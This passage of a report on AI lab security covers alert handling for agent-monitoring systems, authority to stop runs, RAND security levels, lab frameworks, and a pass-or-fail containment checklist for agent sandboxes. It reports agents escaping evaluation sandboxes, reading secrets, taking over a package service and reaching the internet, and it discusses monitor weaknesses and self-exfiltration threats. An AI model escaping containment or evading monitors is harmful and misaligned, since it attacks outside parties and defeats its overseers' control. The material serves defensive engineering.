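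The table applies this formula to 100,000 runs, using the incident rates from Anthropic's July review (about one run in 23,500) and AISI's exercise (10 runs in 122). The two monitors are hypothetical. The sensitive one flags 90 percent of harmful runs and 1 percent of harmless ones, while the selective one flags 60 percent of harmful runs and 0.01 percent of harmless ones.

| Incident rate and monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmful runs missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
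| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's rate, sensitive monitor | 3.8 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's rate, selective monitor | 2.6 | 1.7 | 10 | 20% |
| AISI's rate, sensitive monitor | 7,400 | 820 | 920 | 89% |

At Anthropic's rate, only about one in 260 alerts from the sensitive monitor is real. If each takes half an hour to investigate, staff spend about 500 hours on false alarms, and they may come to assume that the next alert is false too. In a similar case, reviewers of Anthropic's training environments dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer. The selective monitor reduces the work to about five hours but misses four times as many harmful runs.

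A lab can avoid part of this trade-off by responding to alerts in a way that takes little staff time or computing. Ending one run of the example job wastes at most an hour of GPU time, so the lab could let the sensitive monitor end runs automatically and lose only about 1 percent of them. It would wake staff only for the selective monitor or a canary. But if the sensitive monitor tends to stop runs in which the agent tries unusual solutions, the test results may understate what the agent can do, so the lab should report stopped runs separately.

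### Who may stop a run

An alert is useful only if the person who receives it can stop the run and knows they can. FedScoop's article describes an exercise in which an analyst notices that stolen credentials are being used but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. At OpenAI in June, responders correctly traced an alert to the agents, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

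Under its August plan, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The alerts come from its chain-of-thought monitors, which also examine agents' actions. If the teams it pages can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and whoever responds may end the experiment. OpenAI is also working on a system that terminates an evaluation if nobody answers.

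The second target matters more because it makes pausing the default, so staff have to establish that an alert is false before they let the activity continue. Under this rule, staff would have had to pause the agents' activity in June, because responders had already confirmed that it was real.

The July 19 timeline suggests how much the two targets could help. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and together the targets would have required a pause by 13:03. According to OpenAI's log, the 956 secrets were read at 14:43 and the package service's host was taken over at 15:59. However, the alert came from a different security tool, so the targets as written might not have applied to it.

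An hour is also long enough for software to make thousands of attempts. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Automatic blocking therefore has to come first, and people then decide what to do next.

Stopping a run should take less authority than restarting it. Any on-call engineer should be able to stop the example job without asking a manager. Pausing a large training run is more disruptive, but the lab can resume from the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since then. The federal practices require senior leadership to be satisfied with the risk before a restart. In its plan, OpenAI promises to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration.

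### Shutdown and restart

Ending the agent's process may not end the incident, because the agent may have started helpers, copied credentials or left files on other services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the NIST workshop said isolating a single host may not be enough.

For the example job, the lab would block the virtual machine's traffic at the gateway, revoke the run's credential, and freeze the machine so investigators can examine its memory and disk. It would then pause other runs of the same agent. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or task, so responders don't have to find each run individually.

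The lab should practice this regularly on harmless runs. As CISA's Matthew Rogers says about isolating critical infrastructure in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work".

When a run ends normally, the trusted runner collects the results, revokes the credential and destroys the machine, while the records stay in separate storage. After an incident, the federal practices call for preserving the environment first. People should verify the key facts, and investigators should cross-check those facts with models outside the agent's model family.

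Before restarting, the lab rebuilds the environment from trusted copies and confirms that its monitors, allowlists and shutdown tools work. It also checks that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. If the incident happened during training, the recovery shouldn't reinforce the behavior or make it harder to detect.

Replaying an incident tests only the route the agent took last time. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but about 35 hours later an agent reached the internet through the same service. A lab should therefore repeat the supervised escape test after every repair and give the model enough time to look for a new route.

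### Are the federal practices too weak?

The document's practices are voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring them. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and to affect contracts, insurance and lawsuits. That prediction gives little reassurance about reporting, because a lab decides for itself whether an agent's action was "significant" enough to count as an incident, and outsiders may never learn about a near-miss. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require only large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

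In TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues more specifically that the practices leave identity records out of the layers to monitor, although an agent inside another company's systems acts through accounts, tokens and permissions. His company may benefit if businesses spend more on security, but OpenAI's experience supports him, because unusual identity-related requests triggered the July 19 alert that led responders to stop the runs.

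The omission is narrower than the article implies. The practices call for least privilege and for revoking credentials that agents have accessed. ExecutiveGov notes that they also refer to a NIST report on protecting identity tokens. NIST plans to examine how its logging guidance should change for AI incidents, but labs can add identity records without waiting for a revision.

Another objection in the article is that the practices neglect outsiders harmed by agents. Under Practice 8, labs should notify every party whose systems an agent exploited, even if that party wasn't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with its responders. But the document has no instructions for the outsiders themselves. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* mentions separate guidance that five allied countries published in May, but it is for organizations adopting agents,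 and a company can be attacked by someone else's agent without using any itself.

Such a company can treat the attack as an ordinary intrusion if it finds out in time. In a self-check, SANS, a security training organization, asks whether a company's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI notified Australia of one breach after 84 days, while companies typically keep logs for 90 days. A company notified that late would have six days to save its evidence, so it would be wise to keep identity and network logs for longer than labs have so far taken to notify anyone.

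## Which standards apply to AI labs, and how far do the labs meet them?

AI labs face three kinds of security rules: laws, voluntary standards and company frameworks. Laws are binding, and governments can fine labs that break them. Voluntary standards, such as the federal incident practices of October 2026, describe good practice for anyone who chooses to follow them. A company framework is a promise that a lab writes, interprets and can change by itself. The laws contain little technical detail, so most of what a security engineer would recognize as a requirement comes from the standards and frameworks, which are not binding.

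### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct duty. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

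Under the Code, a company first sets a security goal that names the attackers its measures should stop. These attackers must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. To protect its unreleased weights, the company then keeps a register of every device and location that holds them, encrypts the weights, hardens the software that can read them, and checks the backgrounds of people who could get access. The Code also treats the model as a possible insider and suggests sandboxes, such as virtual machines, to stop it from copying its own weights out. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same ends.

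The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, and that month it sent requests for information on security practices. A company that receives a request must provide documents and answers, and the Commission can fine it if they are misleading. The Commission uses these requests to gather evidence, and sending one doesn't mean that it has found a violation.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by following a framework that promises little. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements the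 law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior. Developers may therefore not have to report agents that break into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

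OpenAI has since called for stricter law. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, the companies that host models, and the businesses and people who use them to secure the systems they control. The UK is relying on cooperation for now. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) offers to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not want to mandate them.

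### RAND's five levels

Most discussions of lab security use the security levels that RAND (2024) set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The researchers interviewed 32 people, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights. They fall into nine categories, including exploiting unpatched software, bribing employees, tampering with suppliers' products and breaking in with weapons. Strong protection against one category doesn't protect a lab against the others. Some of the tools are cheap; a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device cost $180.

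The researchers also defined five classes of attacker by the resources behind an operation. Experts then estimated, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each attack vector was for each class in a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. RAND generally introduces a security measure at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it counters. For instance, if the experts gave a form of eavesdropping a 1 for criminal gangs and a 3 for intelligence services, the defense against it would first appear at SL4.

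| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor authentication, least privilege, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate, opportunistic efforts | Weights kept only on servers, frequent software updates, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider threat program, two independent security layers |
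| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber-capable states | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | In the later draft standard, a network with no outside connection |

Much of RAND's advice is to reduce what a lab has to guard. At SL2, a lab should centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on knowing where the weights are. At SL3, it should reduce the number of people with authorized access and harden the interfaces that the remaining users rely on. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

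The levels are approximate. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states, whose most advanced operations rarely become public. SL3 groups disgruntled employees with criminal gangs because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment, although the defenses only partly overlap. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so two labs could both claim SL3 in good faith and mean different things by it.

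### From levels to controls

Someone has to translate a level into specific controls before a lab can be checked against it. The usual starting point is SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls, many of which have blanks for an organization to fill in. A **control overlay** adapts the catalog to one kind of system by selecting controls, filling in blanks and adding guidance, while the original text stays in force.

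For example, one control in the catalog requires an organization to use diverse technologies for components that it chooses. The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies this control to the devices that encrypt traffic between a lab's facilities. Each connection must pass through at least two of these devices in a row, from different suppliers. If one supplier's product has a flaw, the other device still works, which addresses the shared causes of failure that make layers less valuable than they look.

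RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) applies the same method to SL3. It sets out 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, to counter 31 highly feasible attack vectors. RAND expects that a lab could phase them in within six to 12 months, so a lab that had few of the controls and started on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027.

The SL5 standard has far fewer controls. In the version of June 4, 2026, Thiergart and colleagues count 43 across ten of the catalog's 20 families:

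| Family | Controls | Example for a lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System and communications protection | 11 | Hardware caps on data leaving the weight enclaves |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Inspecting hardware for tampering |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security features written into contracts for AI chips |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips that run only signed code |
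| Access control | 4 | Two people to approve operations on weights |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Double-door entrances that admit one person at a time |
| Personnel security | 3 | Five tiers of vetting, depending on access |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software near the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity to each other |
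| Program management | 1 | An insider threat program |

The smaller number doesn't make SL5 easier to reach, because this first revision covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and vetted staff. Its developers want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. Chipmakers must add security features before a chip's design is final, so a lab that waits until it feels threatened won't be able to buy chips that have them. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor to isolate their memory, whereas SL5 would require the chip to control this itself.

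Some requirements would change daily work at a lab. Anyone without the highest clearance would need a continuous escort in the areas that hold protected systems, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Those areas couldn't contain wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Inside the weight enclaves, engineers couldn't write and run code interactively, because all code would have to pass testing and be signed before it runs.

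The draft leaves most ordinary security to existing government baselines and later revisions. The ten families it omits include incident response, and audit and accountability, which covers logging. A lab that treated the 43 controls as a complete checklist would therefore miss important lessons from OpenAI's failures in June and July 2026, which were partly failures to respond to alerts.

The draft also omits measures specific to misaligned AI. Thiergart and colleagues recognize that a model might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems, which they call a distinct form of insider threat. They argue that defenses against state attackers substantially overlap with defenses against such a model, and they expect future revisions to address this threat more directly.

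The draft acknowledges that it can't yet specify some things. It requires labs to screen all outside data for content that could manipulate a model, but the best available detection doesn't work against sophisticated attackers. Private companies can't investigate employees as thoroughly as a government can, and it remains open whether private vetting could ever be enough. A lab's own security chief would certify its facilities, and the draft lists whether this provides meaningful assurance as an open question.

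NIST is writing its own overlays. Its 2025 draft adapts the catalog to high-performance computing centers. A separate project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, is at an earlier stage. In late May 2026, its publications list contained a finished taxonomy of attacks on machine learning but no finished overlay.

NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) previews one of these overlays. Predictive AI means systems that forecast or classify, so this overlay matters less to the labs than those NIST has proposed for agents and for AI developers. The outline assumes that an organization already has the controls in NIST's moderate baseline, a standard set for systems whose failure would do serious but not severe damage. A lab without that baseline would gain much less from the overlay. NIST lets organizations adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

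Industry standards tend to be broader. Version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance (2026), has 247 control objectives. Thirteen are in a section on model security, which covers the protection of weights as well as threats such as poisoned models and prompt injection, the technique that misled Claude Cowork with hidden instructions. The matrix can help a lab check that it hasn't overlooked a subject. But a control objective states a result to achieve, so two labs could meet the same one with defenses of very different strength.

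### What the companies promise

Under their own frameworks, AI companies test whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold and promise stronger security if it has. Companies revise these frameworks, sometimes extensively, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Company and document | Security commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard (applied in May 2025) | Protect weights from criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not from the most capable states or sophisticated insiders |
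| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Have sufficient security controls in place for models with "High" capability, and develop "Critical" standards before continuing to develop a model that reaches that threshold |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Recommends a RAND level for each capability, such as SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it |
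| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Limit access to high-risk models and protect them from theft. For critical risks, stop development and protect the model as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale because it uses RAND's levels. However, Google DeepMind presents them as recommendations for the whole field, arguing that one company's security does little for the public if a competitor loses an equally capable model. Anthropic lists the attackers it expects to stop and those it doesn't, so outsiders can roughly place its standard on the scale. Its description of ASL-3 resembles RAND's SL3, but Anthropic promises less protection against insiders.

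OpenAI lists controls such as layered defenses, restricted access and outside audits, but doesn't say which class of attacker they should stop. Someone could confirm that these controls exist without learning whether they would stop a criminal gang. Where the risk is highest, Meta commits only to security that is commercially practicable, which leaves the company to decide how much it can afford.

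A lab's commitments can also change while it is still working to meet them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, in force since February 2026, reorganized the company's commitments around a published roadmap and regular risk reports. The public may learn more about actual security from regular reports than from a fixed list of commitments, but the reports also make it harder to identify exactly when the company has broken a commitment.

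### What is known about the labs' actual security

Public evidence about security inside the labs comes mainly from the labs themselves, which know things outsiders don't but have an interest in looking competent. Outside raters, such as the experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, rely largely on published documents and companies' answers to questions. These raters can tell a vague policy from a precise one, but they could give a lab a good grade for a policy its engineers ignore.

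The strongest of the three kinds of evidence comes from auditors and hired attackers who examine the working systems, although its strength depends on what the lab lets them examine. A company can pass a respected security audit that covers its customer-facing service but not its research cluster. RAND's SL3 requires much more thorough testing by a well-funded, elite outside team that has access to the system's design and code and also tests what an insider could do. No lab appears to have published the results of such a test against RAND's levels.

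The best-known estimate of the labs' levels is informal. In *Security*, a talk dated May 30, 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving toward a solid SL3, that perhaps a few advanced ones had begun some SL4 measures, and that others were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the task force behind the SL5 standard and knows many of the people who do this work, but stressed that none of it was public. The estimate is now well over a year old and can't show where any particular lab stands today.

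In the same talk, Thiergart mentioned that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which suggests that even SL2 wasn't universal. RAND's SL2 requires a lab to keep weights exclusively on servers, so a lab that kept its important weights on researchers' machines would have missed a basic requirement, regardless of its other defenses.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice doesn't reach SL5, the top of the scale, and that on the present path labs probably won't get there before AI can automate AI research. The institute hosts the task force, so it has an interest in presenting the project as urgent. But the claim about current practice is hard to dispute, because the draft standard requires chip features that labs can't yet buy.

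Anthropic has published the most detailed recent account of a lab's security work. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide hardening program that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls and monitoring couldn't handle.

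Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training, and paused most new product features. Teams could return to their earlier work only after they met strict criteria, which most had done by early summer. The company reports these changes:

- Fewer people and automated programs have standing access to systems with weights or customer data.
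- Computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default.
- Internal services verify each other's identity before they communicate.
- Engineers retired old configurations and shared internal services.
- Workloads run in tighter isolation, and staff can see more of what happens on each host.

These are sensible priorities that match the least-privilege, default-deny and zero-trust measures described in earlier sections. Removing shared services also closes the kind of route that OpenAI's agents used. The description omits how many accounts still have access to weights, how many exceptions the outbound rule allows and whether an outside tester tried to get through. It therefore supports the claim that Anthropic's defenses improved in 2026, but it doesn't show which of RAND's levels they reach.

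Anthropic also acknowledges that the program overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. The incidents it disclosed in July came from this gap, and months of work on the company's own infrastructure could not have prevented them.

Incidents also provide evidence, because they test working systems. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package service, and in July its agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to take over a machine. RAND's SL1 includes restrictions on sharing accounts, and SL2 calls for frequent software updates. OpenAI's research infrastructure thus had at least two weaknesses that RAND's lower levels address. These weaknesses don't establish how well OpenAI protects its weights, because the company could guard the systems that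 hold them much more carefully.

### Secure weights, uncontained agents

A lab could reach a high level on RAND's scale and still let an agent attack someone else's computers. RAND's 2024 report covers the theft, copying or imitation of weights, but not the misuse of legitimate access to a model, so its levels measure how hard a model is to obtain. An agent in an evaluation sandbox can do harm without anyone stealing its weights, because the lab is already running it. None of the harm in the 2026 failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI depended on moving a model's weights out of a lab.

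Suppose the lab in the example job keeps its weights in an isolated store, gives five people access to them and limits outbound data to 1 megabit per second, so that stealing a 2-terabyte model would take half a year. The agent reaches its model through the API, from a machine that holds no weights. If the package mirror still has internet access, the agent might use it to send out a malicious 100-kilobyte package, which would take less than a second even at that rate.

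| Measure | Against theft of weights | Against an agent attacking outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centralize the weights | Leaves fewer places to attack | Little effect, because the agent uses the model remotely |
| Let fewer people near the weights | Reduces insider risk | Little effect |
| Cap outbound data | Can delay a theft by months | Lets small attacks through |
| Block direct and indirect routes out | Closes network routes for a thief | Prevents most attacks over the network |
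| Watch runs live and stop them quickly | Helps if the theft is slow | Limits the damage once an agent gets out |

The two goals overlap, as the fourth row shows, and Thiergart and colleagues are right that many of the same defenses serve both. A lab that isolates its workloads, removes unnecessary accounts and blocks outbound traffic will generally be safer from thieves and from its own agents. But a level assigned for one purpose doesn't show whether the lab applied those defenses to its test environments. These usually hold less of value to a thief, so a program designed to protect weights may well secure the test environments last.

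RAND excludes models with public weights because there is no point in guarding one copy of a model that anyone can download. The EU Code similarly exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable one is already public. These exemptions make sense for preventing theft, but not for containing agents. An agent built on a freely available model can still break out of a sandbox and attack someone else's server, so the lab running it needs the same containment as it would for a secret model.

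Evidence of containment has to come from the environment where the agent runs. An assessor would want to know which machines the sandbox can reach through shared services, what happened when a capable model tried to escape in a supervised test, and how long staff took to stop a run during a drill. Two labs with the same RAND level could differ greatly on these points.

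## How does SANS guidance become a checklist for high-risk compute?

Most AI security guidance consists of instructions such as "apply least privilege" and "use sandboxing". An engineer can agree with all of them and still not know whether the example job is safe to start on a particular machine. A checklist can answer that question if it turns each instruction into a pass-or-fail test. The SANS Institute's AI guidelines are a good starting point because security staff know SANS well, and because a lab has to add so much to the guidelines.

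### SANS and the Top 20

The SANS Institute trains security staff and says it has done so for more than 35 years. Many engineers know it for the "SANS Top 20", a list of security controls that SANS maintained but didn't start. In *What's in a Name?*, Sager describes how the list began in the mid-2000s, when he led a group at the US National Security Agency that looked for vulnerabilities. Organizations had plenty of security advice, but the group kept finding the same problems, and the question Sager heard most often was "what do I do first?"

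A meeting on that question produced a two-page letter to friends in government. The letter grew into a volunteer project that was led by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, and later moved to SANS. According to SANS's account, quoted in Security Current, the group then sent a draft of 20 controls to several hundred organizations in early 2009 and received comments from more than 50.

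The list moved to the Center for Internet Security (CIS) in 2015. CIS reduced it to 18 controls in 2021 and released version 8.1 in June 2024. These CIS Controls describe general practices, while the CIS Benchmarks give settings for particular products. SANS's AI guidelines are a separate, much newer document.

### What the AI guidelines cover

The latest edition appears to be *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), dated December 2025. It has eight categories: conventional security controls, data minimization, supply chain, model engineering, limits on model behavior, handling of inputs and outputs, monitoring, and governance.

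Many descriptions still mention six categories because an earlier draft, *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.1* (2025), had six: access controls, data protection, deployment strategies, inference security, monitoring and governance. SANS's own lists of the six also differ, since Lee's table in *Own AI Securely with SANS* replaces governance with model security. A lab that claims to follow the SANS categories should therefore name the edition.

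The guidelines are strongest on privilege. Abugharbia and colleagues recommend defining exactly which tools an agent needs, avoiding agents with multiple tools, and enforcing access rules outside the model, because users can often persuade a model to ignore rules it is supposed to enforce. Their underlying principle, "zero model trust", is that no model is fully trustworthy and every model needs outside controls, which applies to AI labs at least as well as to banks.

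The SANS guidance includes one line of advice on isolating agents: "Use sandboxing or containerization to restrict the operating environment." An ordinary Docker container would meet this requirement, but a capable agent may be able to break out of one through the kernel it shares with the host.

Version 1.3 has no advice on network segmentation or outbound traffic. Its allowlists cover the external actions an agent requests, such as API calls. The v1.1 draft recommended keeping internal training and inference endpoints off the public internet, but version 1.3 omits this. It also omits some useful questions for teams whose agents run generated code, including how the teams have shown that their safeguards work. Neither edition covers kernels, virtual machines, GPU drivers or the risk of an agent escaping through a shared service.

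These gaps make sense because the guidelines are mainly for organizations adopting AI. One heading reads "The Biggest Risk of AI Is Not Using AI". In *Securing AI in 2025*, Lee advises companies to deploy AI in non-critical systems first and expand as their controls mature. A lab that measures a new model's hacking skills can't follow that advice, because it has to test the dangerous abilities before anyone uses the model for routine work.

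Other guidance deals with agents more directly. In *Securing AI to Benefit From AI*, Kim, a SANS fellow, recommends segmenting agents from one another and continuously checking what they can do rather than what their designers intended. CIS (2026) released a companion guide for agents in April. Its requirements, listed in CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, include strict tool allowlists, human approval for high-impact actions and a full audit trail. *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* (Sander, 2026) identifies the guide's principal author as Astrix, a security vendor that may benefit if companies follow it. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open-source security community, announced an Agent Control Standard. A lab could start the translation below from any of these.

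### From a sentence to a test

The translation takes six steps, shown here for least privilege in the example job:

1. Take a sentence of guidance. For agents, Abugharbia and colleagues advise, "Limit access to only the tools and data required."
2. Restate it as a property of the running system. The job's credential can download packages from the mirror and send prompts to one model, and every other request that uses it fails.
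3. Map the property to a numbered control, so that engineers and auditors can refer to the same requirement. Here it is AC-6, "Least Privilege", in NIST's SP 800-53 catalog.
4. Write a test that can fail. From a fresh sandbox, a script downloads a package and prompts the model, which should work. It then tries to upload a package, prompt a different model and read another run's results, which should not.
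5. Name the evidence and its owner. The evidence is the gateway's log, because an agent could alter a log inside the sandbox. The owner is the engineer in charge of access policies, not the researcher who is waiting for the run.
6. State what happens on failure. The launcher doesn't start the job, and the gateway revokes the credential.

AC-6, the control in the third step, already covers agents. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces its wording, which applies to both users and "processes acting on behalf of users." But the lab still has to decide which access is necessary and fill in the blanks in AC-6's enhancements, which are optional, numbered additions to the control.

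For example, AC-6(8) requires an organization to stop certain software from running with more privileges than the person who started it, but lets the organization choose which software. FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, applies the rule in *Access Control* to all software that isn't explicitly documented as an exception. A lab could use the same wording for its sandboxes and list no exceptions. A sandbox with a working copy of `sudo` would then fail the test.

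Testing a few forbidden requests checks only a small part of what a credential might permit. If a storage service offers 40 operations and the job needs two, a script can try the other 38 on dummy files to check that the service enforces its own policy. The lab should also compare the credential's listed permissions with the approved ones to catch any that nobody thought to test.

### Default-deny boundaries

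For networks, the closest advice from Abugharbia and colleagues is to "Gate access to external actions via allowlists". The example agent has a shell, which might count as one approved tool but can open any connection the machine permits, so the property must cover the machine's traffic as well as the agent's tools. Traffic from the sandbox may reach only the mirror and the model gateway, and neither may forward it to the internet.

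The matching control is SC-7(5). Its text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(5) Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*, requires an organization to deny inbound and outbound traffic by default and allow exceptions. The organization chooses whether to apply this at "managed interfaces", such as the firewall around a zone, to particular systems, or to both. A lab that applies it only at the firewall can comply while its sandboxes communicate freely behind it. Agents at OpenAI used a shared service as a message board, so a lab should choose both.

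The lab can test the boundary with its own outside server instead of a public website. From inside the sandbox, a script tries to reach this server over several protocols and over both IPv4 and IPv6, the internet's two addressing systems, because engineers sometimes write rules for only one. The script also looks up a unique name in a domain the lab owns. The logs for the server and the domain should show a control probe from an ordinary connected machine and nothing from the sandbox.

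OpenAI's network would probably have passed this test on July 9, when an agent got out through the package service. A lab therefore has to repeat the probes from the mirror, as if an agent had taken it over. The network team is responsible for both tests, and the outside servers' logs are the evidence. If a probe from the sandbox reaches those servers, the lab doesn't start the job. If a probe from the mirror reaches them, the lab stops every job that can contact the mirror.

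### Monitoring

Abugharbia and colleagues recommend audit trails "across the stack", including prompts, model outputs and tool calls. These records can miss much of what an agent with a shell does. Running a script is a single tool call, but the script might scan thousands of addresses. Even a complete record doesn't stop an attack if nobody acts on it. The checklist should therefore require that a forbidden action triggers an alert to someone who can stop the run, and that the run stops within a set time even if nobody answers.

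SI-4, NIST's control for system monitoring, requires organizations to detect attacks and unauthorized connections. Each organization decides what to look for, how to look, and who receives the results. For the example job, the lab could monitor for attempts to reach an unapproved address, any use of a decoy key, and the loss of a sensor, and send alerts to the on-call engineer.

To test this, the lab stages a harmless violation, such as a scan of a decoy machine, without warning the on-call staff. It measures the time until the run stops, because OpenAI's alert in June 2026 worked but the run continued for another week. As evidence, the lab records the times of the violation, the alert, the human response and the stop. The head of security operations is responsible for the test. If the test fails, the lab starts no new high-risk runs that rely on the same monitor.

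Under the same rule as for escape tests, the lab needs about 60 staged violations in a row to trigger alerts before it can be 95 percent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 5 percent of similar violations. That result doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a different kind of violation, such as slow theft through a permitted connection.

### How RAND's baseline compares

RAND's baseline controls for the design phase are closer to what a lab needs than SANS's v1.3 guidelines. They include network segmentation, hardened training environments and log storage that nobody can alter, none of which the SANS guidelines specify. Each control has an identifier and a short rationale. RAND also provides further controls for each phase of a system's life, ranked by a weighted sum of the threats they address, but warns that an organization's own priorities may differ.

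RAND's baseline controls need the same translation as SANS's advice. The least-privilege control, HT.ACA-1, covers access to sensitive data and is listed under "human talent", so a lab has to extend it to agents. COP.NSI-1 recommends a firewall that scans traffic for attack signatures, or patterns from known attacks. Such a firewall could still allow every connection that matches none of these patterns, which is the opposite of default-deny. Only one design control appears to set a number an auditor could check directly, a 90-day retention period for records of physical access to computing facilities.

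### The checklist

The 24 rows below apply to environments that run a capable agent with shell tools. Rows 1 to 6 cover the network, 7 to 11 the kernel and the isolation around it, 12 to 15 identity, 16 to 18 supporting services, 19 to 22 monitoring, and 23 and 24 shutdown. Each group needs a named owner with the authority to fix what fails.

The last column shows where each requirement comes from. Codes that begin with AC, RA, SC or SI come from NIST's catalog, and those that begin with A, CC or COP followed by a period come from RAND's baseline. "Federal" means the incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. "Synthesis" marks requirements that draw on the 2026 incidents and the engineering in earlier sections rather than on one of these documents. The tests and frequencies are synthesis in every row.

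| Row | Requirement | Test | Evidence | How often | Does failure block the run? | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The sandbox reaches only listed destinations | Probe a lab-owned outside server | Outside server's log | Every run | Yes | SC-7(5) |
| 2 | Sandboxes can't contact each other | Connect to a neighboring test sandbox | Log on the neighbor's host | Every run | Yes | SC-7(21) |
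| 3 | Name lookups stay inside the lab | Look up a unique name in a lab-owned domain | Outside name server's log | Every run | Yes | Synthesis |
| 4 | Metadata, management and control-plane addresses are closed | Try to connect to each | Firewall log | Every run | Yes | A.NSI-1 |
| 5 | The package mirror has no route to the internet | Repeat the outside probes from the mirror | Outside servers' logs | Daily and after changes | Yes, for every job that uses the mirror | Synthesis |
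| 6 | Zones with weights stay under their outbound limit | Send dummy data through all exits at once | Combined traffic count | Monthly | Yes, for jobs in those zones | SC-7(10) |
| 7 | The agent has its own virtual machine | Confirm from the host that the job runs under a guest kernel | Host record | Every run | Yes | Synthesis |
| 8 | Kernels have current patches | Compare running versions with known fixes | Scan report | Daily | Yes, if an exploit is public | RA-5 |
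| 9 | Kernel settings match the approved list | Read the live values | Checker's output | Every boot | Yes | CC.TES-1 |
| 10 | The GPU can't reach memory outside its guest | Check that the IOMMU is on and the GPU has one guest | Host boot log | Every boot | Yes | Synthesis |
| 11 | Nothing remains from the previous run | Leave a marker on disk and in GPU memory, then search for it in the next guest | Search result | Weekly | Yes | SC-4 |
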